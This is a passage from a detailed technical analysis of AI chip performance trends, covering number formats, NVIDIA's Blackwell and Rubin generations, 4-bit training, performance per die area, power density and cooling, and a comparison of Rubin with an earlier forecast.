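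Using fewer bits speeds up a chip only if it has circuits designed to exploit them. Blackwell processes 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, probably because both use the same multipliers.

In 2023, Epoch AI compared each chip's throughput in newer number formats with its throughput in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. On average, chips were about 5 times as fast in TF32 (a 19-bit format for tensor cores), 8 times as fast in 16-bit tensor arithmetic and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. For the H100, the figures were about 7, 15 and 30. Its throughput doubled from TF32 to 16 bits and again from 16 to 8 bits. The sevenfold gain from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to TF32 came from using tensor cores and multiplying shorter fractions.

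Epoch AI warned against attributing these ratios to bit length alone, since NVIDIA had optimised the H100 for the shorter formats. The ratios also compare parts of a single chip rather than progress over time, so a company could raise them by neglecting its 32-bit cores.

### NVIDIA's thousandfold gain

In a 2023 talk described in Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a thousandfold gain in single-GPU inference performance over ten years.

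| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions, such as those for tensor cores | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process, 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% |
| Product | 1,000 | 100% |

The factors multiply to exactly 1,000, but the process factor looks far too small. The endpoint matches the H100's 3,958 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. The starting point is probably the K20X of 2012, a 28-nanometre chip whose 2,688 ordinary cores ran at 732 MHz and reached 3.9 TFLOP/s in dense 32-bit arithmetic. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, 11.3 times the K20X's 7.1 billion. A process factor of 2.5 can't include that increase, so the factors for instructions and number formats must include most of the benefit of the extra transistors.

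The four-factor identity breaks down the same gain differently. This version counts each halving of the number of bits as a doubling of performance, as on the H100, and combines die area and transistor density into the number of transistors.

| Source of the gain, K20X to H100 | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, 32 to 8 bits | 4 | 20% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% |
| Number of transistors | 11.3 | 35% |
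| Clock frequency | 2.5 | 13% |
| Operations per transistor per cycle | 4.5 | 22% |

Transistors and clock speed now account for 48% of the gain, though some of the transistors came from a larger die and some of the clock speed from design. Dally's factor of 16 for formats is the square of 4, which suggests that it measures how much smaller an 8-bit multiplier is than a 32-bit one. That is a reasonable measure, but it is larger than the gain users get on an actual chip, where performance doubles each time the number of bits is halved.

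The headline figure also includes a gain from sparsity, which Patel and Chen say most AI labs ignore when running models, because removing half the weights tends to hurt accuracy and the available software falls far short of doubling the speed. Without sparsity, the gain is 500-fold. Without sparsity or the change in number format, it is 31-fold on Dally's figures and 126-fold on the second breakdown. Excluding both lowers the annual rate from 2.0x to between 1.4x and 1.6x.

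Del Sozzo and colleagues make a similar complaint about "Huang's law", the name for NVIDIA's rapid gains. They find that mixing formats from 16 down to 4 bits gives a rate of progress nearly double their own estimate, and they consider further gains of this kind implausible. Their 16-bit series also includes a format change, because it uses 32-bit throughput for chips before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware.

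### From the B200 to the B300

NVIDIA's B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, is close to a pure design change from the B200. NVIDIA lists the same TSMC process (4NP) and transistor count (208 billion) for both, and each has two dies near the reticle limit. In a 2024 presentation, Tirumala and Wong of NVIDIA put the combined area of the Blackwell dies at over 1,600 mm². The next table uses NVIDIA's specifications for its eight-GPU servers, divided by eight and converted to dense throughput where necessary.

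| Format | B200 (trillion operations per second) | B300 (trillion operations per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 9,000 | 13,500 | 1.50 |
| 8-bit floating point | 4,500 | 4,500 | 1.00 |
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit integer | 4,500 | about 190 | 0.04 |
| 64-bit | 37 | 1.25 | 0.03 |

A faster clock can't explain the 4-bit gain, because it would have raised 8-bit and 16-bit throughput too. NVIDIA must have added 4-bit multipliers, or circuits that let existing multipliers do more 4-bit work. It also doubled the rate at which the chip calculates exponentials, a step that can slow language models down. The faster version of the B300 draws 17% more power than the faster version of the B200, so 4-bit throughput per watt improved by only 29%.

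To make room for this, NVIDIA removed nearly all of the 64-bit capability, which scientific simulations need and AI models don't. A 64-bit number has 53 fraction bits, so its multiplier needs 2,809 one-bit products, about 700 times as many as a 4-bit multiplier. By that crude count, removing the 64-bit circuits would free enough space for 25,000 TFLOP/s of 4-bit arithmetic. The actual gain was 4,500 TFLOP/s, presumably because adders and wiring also take up space and NVIDIA used some of the area for other things. NVIDIA can't repeat this because almost no 64-bit capability remains.

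Throughput doesn't always change by the same factor in every format, and assuming that it does leads to mistakes. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* extended the 1.5-fold gain to 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, with question marks, but those formats didn't improve. A later table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) makes 8-bit throughput appear to more than double, from 4.5 to 10 PFLOP/s (thousands of TFLOP/s), because it compares a dense figure for the B200 with a sparse one for the B300.

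For a forecaster, the B300's gain depends on the unit. In the faster version, its 4-bit speed raises its TPP to 60,000, so Dean's supply model would count it as 3.8 H100s, compared with 2.5 for the B200. By Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, both chips count as 2.5. (Rubin's gain over Blackwell varies even more with the format.)

### The accelerator wall

Design changes like these raise the question of how long chips could keep improving if transistors didn't. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, approached it by measuring how much past chips had relied on better transistors. They split each gain into two factors:

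reported gain = gain in physical potential × gain from specialisation

Physical potential is the performance expected from a chip's transistors, given their number, their speed and the power available. Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimated it with a model based on datasheets for 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 GPUs. The model estimates the number of transistors from the die area and process, limits how many can be active within the power budget, and adjusts for their speed. In the model, an 800 mm² chip on a 5-nanometre process has about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45-nanometre chip if power is unlimited, but only about 300 times if power is limited to 800 watts.

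Dividing a chip's reported gain by its gain in physical potential leaves the part due to specialisation. That part includes gains from better algorithms and software as well as from better circuits.

| Task | Type of chip | Total gain in performance | Gain from specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, per mm² | Custom chips | 510 | 1.7 |
| Video decoding | Custom chips | up to 64 | below 1 for the fastest |
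| Game graphics | GPUs | 13 to 16 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Image-recognition networks | Reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) | about 9 to 24 | up to 6 |

For Bitcoin mining, better transistors account for 92% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest gains from specialisation came when miners changed the type of chip. Custom chips were eventually about 600,000 times better per square millimetre than Fuchs and Wentzlaff's baseline, a general-purpose processor, but improvement among the custom chips contributed only about 600-fold of that. In graphics, the first designs on a new process tended to use its transistors less well than the last designs on the old process used theirs.

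Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that specialisation has diminishing returns, because there are only so many good ways to arrange a fixed calculation on a fixed number of transistors. Once designers have found them, further gains depend on the transistors. In a summary for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, they noted that the tasks that best justify a special chip, which are stable, well understood and highly parallel, are also the ones that run out of design improvements soonest. Neural networks were an exception in 2019 and still showed returns from specialisation, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected those returns to level off as the field matured.

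Dividing the dense throughput of NVIDIA's later chips by their transistor count gives a rough version of the specialisation measure, although the result also reflects clock speed and power.

| TFLOP/s per billion transistors | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5.9 | 5.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Shortest floating-point format on the chip | 5.9 | 5.8 | 24.7 | 48.1 | 72.1 |

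(The Blackwell figures are for the faster versions.)

In 16-bit arithmetic, the prediction looks right so far. Throughput per transistor doubled once, with the H100, partly because of its faster clock, and has been flat since. The B200 has 2.5 times the H100's throughput but 2.6 times its transistors. The 1.25-fold gain that Dean could not attribute to area or a new node is weak evidence of better use of each transistor, because transistor density rose by about 30% between the two chips, more than enough to account for it. NVIDIA may still deserve credit for packing transistors more densely on a similar process.

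The twelvefold rise in the second row, from the V100 to the B300, is weaker evidence against Fuchs and Wentzlaff than it looks, because the chips no longer do the same calculation. Developers now accept coarser numbers, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff's measure counts that change of algorithm as specialisation. They had assumed that a task's calculations would settle down as it matured, but that hasn't happened yet in AI.

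Their projections for the end of transistor improvement remain untested because they treated 5 nanometres as the final process, and TSMC has since moved on to N3 and N2. The model's physical projections have held up well, though. It projected about 100 billion transistors for the largest 5-nanometre dies, and each Blackwell die has 104 billion.

### Do models keep their accuracy in 4 bits?

A smaller number format is an efficiency gain only if the model performs about as well with it. If developers need a larger model or a longer training run to make up for the lower precision, the extra computation reduces the gain.

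It is reasonable to count the step from 16 to 8 bits as a real gain, because developers already train models in 8 bits. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes 8-bit training as widely adopted, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek also trains in an 8-bit framework.

Four-bit formats are much harder to use. A 4-bit number in NVFP4 can be only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. To cover a wider range, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number. Training also depends on very small corrections to the weights, and rounding to the nearest value would always turn a correction of 0.1 into 0. NVIDIA's method rounds such values at random, so that 0.1 becomes 0.5 one time in five and the average stays correct.

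With this and other techniques, NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and compared it with an 8-bit version. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit version's for most of training and slightly over 1.5% higher near the end. It scored 62.58% on a broad knowledge test, almost the same as the 8-bit version's 62.62%, but averaged 56.7% on coding tests, compared with 59.5% for the 8-bit version. NVIDIA suspected that the coding difference was noise.

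That test didn't measure speed, because NVIDIA had only simulated the 4-bit arithmetic, as *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains. The Nemotron 3 models used the real 4-bit circuits. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA tried switching to 8 bits late in training, which lowered the loss but didn't improve scores on tasks. The largest model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion weights and trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its loss averaged less than 0.4% above that of 16-bit training. NVIDIA estimated this by switching copies of the partly trained model to 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, which takes much less compute than training a second model from the start but may miss damage done before the switch.

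None of these runs was entirely 4-bit. NVIDIA keeps about 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, in a longer format. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, found that this is still necessary with an improved method. When they put every layer of a model with 8 billion weights into 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% in 16 bits, the model finished 1 trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above the 16-bit version's. They also found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Short tests are therefore poor evidence that 4-bit training will work in a long run.

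The layers kept in longer formats take up a disproportionate share of training time. NVIDIA rates 4-bit arithmetic at twice the speed of 8-bit on the B200 in its GB200 module and three times on the B300 in the equivalent GB300. If 85% of the arithmetic runs in 4 bits and 15% in 16 bits, training is 1.4 times as fast as in 8 bits on the B200 and 1.7 times as fast on the B300, rather than 2 and 3 times. Running the sensitive layers in 8 bits instead of 16 would raise these gains to 1.7 and 2.3 times. The techniques that keep 4-bit training stable also need extra computation. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2025) points out that the amount is often unclear.

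Making up a small difference in loss can also take considerable computation. If doubling the training computation lowers the loss by 3.4%, an illustrative rate, closing a 1% gap takes 22% more computation and closing a 0.4% gap takes 8% more. The 1.4-fold gain would then shrink to about 1.1 or 1.3, respectively. This estimate is pessimistic, because the higher loss had little effect on most of NVIDIA's task scores.

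It isn't clear whether the penalty matters more or less for the largest models. Earlier formulas treated 4-bit training as equivalent to using a somewhat smaller model or less data, so developers could compensate by increasing either. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that remains however large the model or dataset becomes. A fixed penalty matters more as the rest of the avoidable loss shrinks, so the new formula implies that developers with larger computing budgets should use more bits. It predicts loss more accurately than earlier formulas, with up to 11 times less squared error, but the researchers fitted it to models with at most 0.9 billion weights. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has about 600 times as many weights, had a smaller gap than the small models did. But NVIDIA kept that model's sensitive layers in longer formats,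 so the two results don't contradict each other.

Coarser numbers cause fewer problems when running a finished model than when training one, and some developers use 4 bits only for running the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes adapting many of the model's weights to 4 bits late in training and converting them back to 8 bits for the training arithmetic. The model uses the 4-bit weights directly when it generates text, which reduces the data it reads from memory. For this kind of training, the right figure to forecast is the chip's 8-bit throughput rather than its 4-bit peak.

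Even if 4-bit training becomes routine, the gain from shorter formats can't continue for long. NVIDIA's chips went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and two more would leave only one bit per number.

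## How fast has performance per square millimetre grown?

The table below shows dense 16-bit performance per square millimetre of compute die for NVIDIA's five flagships since 2017. Using 16-bit arithmetic throughout excludes gains from shorter number formats, and dividing by the total area of the compute dies excludes gains from adding dies.

| | Release year | Dense 16-bit throughput (TFLOP/s) | Compute-die area (mm²) | TFLOP/s per mm² | Rated power (watts) | Watts per mm² |
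|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 815 | 0.15 | 300 | 0.37 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 826 | 0.38 | 400 | 0.48 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 814 | 1.22 | 700 | 0.86 |
| B200 (in the GB200) | 2024 | 2,500 | about 1,630 (estimate) | 1.53 | 1,200 | 0.74 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | about 1,630 (estimate) | 2.45 | 1,800 to 2,300 | 1.10 to 1.41 |

Both estimated areas are the H100's area doubled. NVIDIA describes Rubin's two dies as reticle limited but doesn't give their size, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each at around 800 mm². Rubin has two power figures because customers can choose between two power settings. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes the defaults as 1,800 watts for efficiency and 2,300 watts for speed.

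From the V100 to Rubin, throughput rose 32-fold per chip and 16-fold per square millimetre over nine years. That is 1.47x a year per chip and 1.36x a year per square millimetre. The second rate is almost exactly the 1.35x a year that Dean assumed for gains in silicon efficiency.

Most of that growth came between 2017 and 2022, when throughput grew 1.51x a year both per chip and per square millimetre because the dies stayed the same size. Since the H100, it has grown 1.42x a year per chip but only 1.19x per square millimetre, so the per-chip figures understate how much growth per unit of silicon has slowed.

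Uncertainty about Rubin's die area hardly affects the growth rate. The rate since 2022 is 1.20x if its dies total 1,600 mm², and 1.18x if they are as large as the reticle limit allows, at 1,716 mm². The choice of which dies to count matters more. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Rubin has two separate tiles for communicating with other chips, which frees space on the main dies for arithmetic. The H100's 814 mm² includes such communication circuits. If Rubin's tiles added 200 mm² (an illustrative figure), the rate would fall to 1.16x.

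### A trend from five chips

A log-linear fit to the five per-area figures gives growth of 1.37x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 1.26x to 1.50x. That range may be too narrow, because it assumes that the chips scatter randomly around a steady trend. From each chip to the next, annual growth was 1.35x, 1.79x, 1.12x and 1.26x. The average would be 1.26x over the other seven years if the step from the A100 to the H100 were excluded, and 1.44x if the step from the H100 to the B200 were excluded instead.

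The H100 was 49% above the fitted line, so growth rates tend to look low if they start from it and high if they end with it. This probably explains some of the slowdown since 2022, and it would be rash to treat 1.19x as the new trend. But growth also slowed because NVIDIA stayed on a similar process for Blackwell and used much of Rubin's extra circuitry for shorter number formats.

The choice of starting chip also makes a large difference. NVIDIA's 2016 flagship, the P100, had no tensor cores and reached about 19 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* lists its die at 610 mm².

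| Starting chip | Years to Rubin | Annual growth per chip | Annual growth per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 10 | 1.71x | 1.55x |
| V100 | 9 | 1.47x | 1.36x |
| A100 | 6 | 1.53x | 1.37x |
| H100 | 4 | 1.42x | 1.19x |
| B200 | 2 | 1.26x | 1.26x |

Starting in 2016 instead of 2017 raises the long-run growth rate per square millimetre from 1.36x to 1.55x, because throughput per square millimetre rose almost fivefold between the P100 and the V100. That jump came from the introduction of tensor cores, which can't be repeated, so 2017 is the better starting point for a forecast.

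### The slowdown depends on the number format

The rate since the H100 ranges from slightly negative to very fast, depending on the format.

| H100 to Rubin, dense | H100 (TFLOP/s) | Rubin (TFLOP/s) | Annual growth per chip | Annual growth per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 67 | 130 | 1.18x | 0.99x |
| 16-bit | 989 | 4,000 | 1.42x | 1.19x |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 17,500 | 1.72x | 1.45x |
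| Shortest format on each chip (8-bit, then 4-bit) | 1,979 | 35,000 | 2.05x | 1.72x |

The Rubin figures are from NVIDIA's specifications. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers raises throughput 4.4-fold on Rubin, compared with twofold on the H100. Chu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's tensor cores for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but left it unchanged for 16-bit numbers, because it expected most work to move to the shorter formats.

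For a developer who already trains in 8 bits, progress per square millimetre has therefore barely slowed. But the 8-bit rate of 1.45x overstates how fast the silicon itself improved, because it partly reflects NVIDIA's decision to favour 8-bit over 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit rate is too low for the same reason, since NVIDIA could have made Rubin faster at 16-bit arithmetic by giving up some 8-bit speed. The underlying improvement is presumably between the two.

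### Why published growth rates differ

Growth rates for AI chips often come from four studies, none of which divides performance by die area. Two are by Epoch AI, a 2023 hardware study and a 2026 series on performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers the chips in the world's largest AI systems.

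| Study | Measure | Period | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 32-bit throughput of ordinary cores, per chip | 2010–2023 | 1.35x |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit throughput of each year's top NVIDIA GPU | 2007–2025 | 1.69x |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same for all 102 GPUs | 2007–2025 | 1.62x |
| Pilz and colleagues | 16-bit throughput per chip in leading supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.6x |
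| Epoch AI, 2026 | TPP per dollar of chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.49x |

Epoch AI's 1.35x is the lowest because it leaves out tensor cores and 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI found nearly the same rate in a separate set of 1,948 GPUs, most of them not used for AI, which suggests the trend came from industry-wide advances. That rate no longer describes NVIDIA's flagships. Between the V100 and Rubin, the 32-bit throughput per chip of their ordinary cores grew only 1.26x a year, as NVIDIA gave more of the die to tensor cores.

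Del Sozzo and colleagues found a much higher rate partly because they treated tensor cores as a continuation of the same series. They reason that tensor cores and ordinary cores take up the same space, so a designer can trade one for the other. Their series also switches from 32-bit to 16-bit throughput in 2016, and they estimate that 16-bit hardware and then tensor cores raised throughput roughly tenfold in 2016 and 2017. This jump is close to the middle of their period, where it most affects the slope of a fitted line. By a rough calculation, removing a tenfold jump at that point would lower their rate from 1.69x to about 1.4x a year.

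They also count a two-die package as one GPU, but this has much less effect because Blackwell appears only in the last two years of the series. Halving its throughput would lower the fitted rate by three or four percentage points. The same choice matters far more over the short period from the H100 to Rubin, where it accounts for the whole difference between 1.42x and 1.19x.

Pilz and colleagues compared their 1.6x with a rate of 1.38x for 16-bit throughput in AI chips generally. They suggested that the rates differ because leading supercomputers use leading chips. If NVIDIA's range is a guide, that can't be the whole explanation, because Del Sozzo and colleagues found a gap of only six percentage points between the growth rates for its top GPUs and for all its GPUs.

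The period probably matters more. V100s supplied over 90% of the installed performance in the supercomputer dataset from 2019 to 2021, and H100s supplied over half by July 2024. The H100 has 7.9 times the performance of the V100, which works out to 1.58x a year over the four and a half years from the start of 2020. The study therefore covers the two fastest steps in the per-area table and ends before Blackwell became common. Because the V100 and H100 dies are nearly the same size, the study's 1.6x a year is also close to the growth rate per square millimetre, but only for that unusually good period.

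Growth rates for the same chips over the same years can differ depending on what performance is divided by. For all 102 GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit throughput grew 62% a year per GPU, 41% per dollar and 33% per unit of memory bandwidth. For the top GPUs, it grew 69% a year per GPU and 55% per watt.

### Performance per dollar rises in bursts

Epoch AI's 2026 series measures average performance per dollar rather than the best chip's. For each quarter, it divides the combined TPP of all AI chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

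Performance per dollar rarely grew at the fitted rate of 1.49x a year. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly bought H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell. The series covers twelve quarters and one major change of generation. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold, or 1.40x a year, noticeably less than the fitted rate.

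Part of the growth in the series also comes from a change of number format. TPP for the GB300, the module with the faster version of the B300, is based on its 4-bit speed, and more than half of spending in the last quarter of 2025 went on this module. Using its 8-bit speed instead would lower that quarter's average by about 18% and reduce growth between the first and last quarters from 1.40x to 1.31x a year.

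Epoch AI uses selling prices for NVIDIA's chips but procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's, because Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent them out. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300. A shift in spending from NVIDIA to Google would therefore raise average performance per dollar even if neither company improved its chips.

### How much of the gain came from more power?

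A watt is one joule per second, so throughput per unit of area splits into two factors:

throughput per mm² = watts per mm² × operations per joule

| Step, 16-bit dense | Gain in throughput per mm² | Change in watts per mm² | Change in operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 2.46 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| A100 to H100 | 3.22 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| H100 to B200 | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.47 |
| B200 to Rubin at 1,800 watts | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
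| B200 to Rubin at 2,300 watts | 1.60 | 1.92 | 0.83 |

The B200 draws less power per square millimetre than the H100, so its small gain came entirely from better efficiency. With Rubin the opposite happened. At 1,800 watts, nearly all of the 16-bit gain per square millimetre comes with extra power, and at 2,300 watts Rubin does fewer 16-bit operations per joule than the B200. (NVIDIA doesn't specify a power setting for the peak of 4,000 TFLOP/s, but it probably needs the higher one.)

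Rubin still performs 1.8 to 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the B200, and its rated power includes memory that is 2.8 times as fast. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reported that early samples running the language model DeepSeek R1 delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a GB200 rack. That result depends on memory, links and software as well as arithmetic, so it can't replace the peak figures in a series that goes back to 2017.

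Over the two generations since the H100, watts per square millimetre rose by a factor of 1.28 to 1.64, depending on Rubin's power setting. On a logarithmic scale, this is 36% to 70% of the gain in throughput per square millimetre. These shares overstate the importance of power, because cutting a chip's power reduces its throughput by a smaller proportion. TSMC's figures imply that power draw rises roughly as clock speed raised to an exponent of 2.5, and the 350-watt and 700-watt versions of the H100 imply an exponent of 2.6.

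With an exponent of 2.5, a Rubin limited to the H100's 0.86 watts per square millimetre would have about 1.7 to 1.8 times the H100's throughput per square millimetre, rather than 2.0 times. The annual growth rate since 2022 would then be 1.13x to 1.16x instead of 1.19x. The same adjustment lowers the rate since 2017 from 1.36x to about 1.29x, although the rule may not hold over a three- or fourfold change in power density. The V100 is also a low starting point, because it used the same 300 watts as the P100 on a third more silicon, which made its power density 25% lower.

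### How far can cooling go?

For a long time, the standard server card limited GPU power. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that such a card can receive only about 300 watts without special power supplies and cabling, and 60 of the 102 GPUs in their dataset are rated between 200 and 300 watts. Among the top GPUs, rated power grew 8.6% a year, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Since the H100, it has grown 27% to 35% a year, depending on which power setting is used for Rubin.

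Experts have tended to underestimate how much heat NVIDIA could remove. In 2022, Gwennap called the H100's 700 watts "scorching" in *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead*. In September 2025, Patel, Nishball and Chen estimated in *Another Giant Leap* that the Rubin CPX, a planned single-die relative of Rubin, would draw about 800 watts. They didn't consider more than 1 watt per square millimetre feasible. Five months later, Chu and colleagues reported the 2,300-watt setting for the main Rubin chip, or 1.4 watts per square millimetre of compute die.

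The prediction was more accurate than it looks from those numbers. The CPX had an awkward layout in which two circuit boards shared one cold plate, a metal block with coolant flowing through it. Patel and colleagues also excluded memory from the 800 watts, whereas Rubin's 2,300 watts cover the whole package. If a quarter of Rubin's power went to the memory and communication tiles, the compute dies would draw about 1.06 watts per square millimetre.

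The temperature of a die depends on three things:

die temperature = coolant temperature + watts per mm² × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance here is the temperature rise for each watt per square millimetre, and it depends on the materials between the die and the coolant. NVIDIA designed Rubin's racks for coolant that enters at 45 °C. With an illustrative limit of 90 °C for the die, the resistance could be as high as 52 °C per watt per square millimetre at the H100's power density of 0.86 watts per square millimetre, but only 32 at 1.41 watts per square millimetre. Chu and colleagues report that the materials in Rubin include liquid metal between the lid and the cold plate, and a layer of gold on the lid to prevent corrosion.

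Colder water would also help. With a resistance of 32, coolant at 35 °C would allow about 1.7 watts per square millimetre. This calculation ignores the hot spots on any real die, but it suggests that Rubin has not reached the limit of liquid cooling. Warm water is cheaper because a data centre can often cool it with outside air instead of refrigeration. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* also judged that the existing Blackwell rack could cool 1,800-watt GPUs with minor changes.

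The electricity required may discourage higher power densities before cooling becomes the limit. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin's faster setting raises a whole rack's power draw by 20% but its performance by much less. Several large cloud companies and AI labs already run their GPUs below maximum power to save energy and because they can't get enough electricity.

NVIDIA advertises a power-management system that fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget, with what it calls minimal impact on performance. Its example is a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubins, or 2,500 watts per GPU, including everything else at the site. Patel and colleagues had estimated that a rack of 72 would draw about 190 kilowatts, or 2,600 watts per GPU, before counting the rest of the building. The GPUs at such a site would therefore have to average less than their rated power, yet NVIDIA still lists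 the site's 16-bit throughput as 40,000 times the full peak of 4,000 TFLOP/s.

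## How did the forecast compare with the Rubin chip?

Rubin reaches 4,000 TFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, two thirds of the 6,000 that Dean predicted in April 2025. But the forecast's supply model counts chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), and by that measure a Rubin equals 8.8 H100s, more than the predicted 6.

The table gives the specifications of one Rubin package, mostly from NVIDIA. The 8-bit integer speed is from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, and the number of SMs on the dies is from HWCooling, which counted them in a diagram.

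| One Rubin | |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 4,000 TFLOP/s |
| 8-bit floating point, dense | 17,500 TFLOP/s |
| 4-bit (NVFP4), dense | 35,000 TFLOP/s |
| 4-bit (NVFP4), sparse | 50,000 TFLOP/s |
| 8-bit integer | 250 trillion operations per second |
| Compute dies | two, both reticle limited, on a 3-nanometre process |
| Transistors | 336 billion |
| Working SMs | 224, of about 248 on the dies |
| Memory | 288 GB, at 19.2 to 22 terabytes per second |

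(The memory speed is a range because NVIDIA's specification table lists 19.2, while its article on the architecture promises up to 22.)

Rubin's sparse 4-bit speed of 50,000 TFLOP/s is only 1.4 times its dense speed, which NVIDIA lists as 35,000. HWCooling instead lists the dense speed as 25,000, half the sparse figure, which is the ratio for the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports a fivefold gain over Blackwell in inference, but it apparently compares Rubin's sparse speed with the dense speed of the faster B200 version, which is 10,000. The gain is 3.5-fold when both speeds are dense.

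The sparse mode may be more useful than it was on older chips. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), NVIDIA says most models can use it without changes or further training. That would help when running models, but NVIDIA lists only dense figures for training.

### When it shipped

NVIDIA began shipping Rubin in racks of 72 during the quarter ending October 25, 2026, which fits Dean's expectation of mass production in late 2026. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies put the racks into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Blackwell.

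NVIDIA hasn't said how many Rubin chips it shipped. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts revenue from the new racks at $20 billion, which is 19% of NVIDIA's data-centre sales for the quarter. At an illustrative $6 million per rack, that would be about 3,300 racks, or 240,000 Rubin chips. That is a fast start, but most of the chips NVIDIA sold that quarter were still Blackwells.

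### From the B200 to Rubin

Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as the B200 (336 billion against 208 billion) on about the same area of compute die. NVIDIA used the extra transistors to build more SMs and widen the tensor cores, and also raised the clock. It doesn't publish Rubin's clock speed, but dividing throughput by the number of SMs and by the number of operations each SM performs per cycle gives an estimate. The next table shows this calculation for the ordinary B200, which has 148 working SMs.

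| | B200 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working SMs | 148 | 224 | 1.51 |
| 16-bit operations per SM per cycle | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1.00 |
| Implied clock in 16-bit (GHz) | 1.86 | 2.18 | 1.17 |
| **16-bit throughput (TFLOP/s)** | 2,250 | 4,000 | 1.78 |
| 8-bit operations per SM per cycle | 16,384 | 32,768 | 2.00 |
| Implied clock in 8-bit (GHz) | 1.86 | 2.38 | 1.28 |
| **8-bit throughput (TFLOP/s)** | 4,500 | 17,500 | 3.89 |

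The B200's operations per cycle are inferred. If each SM did only 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle, as in the H100, the chip would need an unworkably high clock of 3.7 GHz to reach its rated throughput.

The two clock estimates for Rubin differ by 9%. At 2.38 GHz, the chip would reach 4,375 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so either NVIDIA rounded down or the tensor cores run more slowly in that format. The throughput of the ordinary 32-bit cores suggests a clock of about 2.27 GHz, between the two estimates, if each SM still has 128 of these cores.

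The doubled work per cycle comes from a change in how the tensor cores multiply matrices. Each number in the result is a sum of products, taken along a row of one matrix and a column of the other. The length of that row and column is called K. NVIDIA says Rubin processes twice as much of K per cycle, so a multiplication that took four passes on Blackwell takes two. Chu and colleagues reported that NVIDIA widened the cores only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

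The four-factor identity gives the same totals from transistors instead of SMs.

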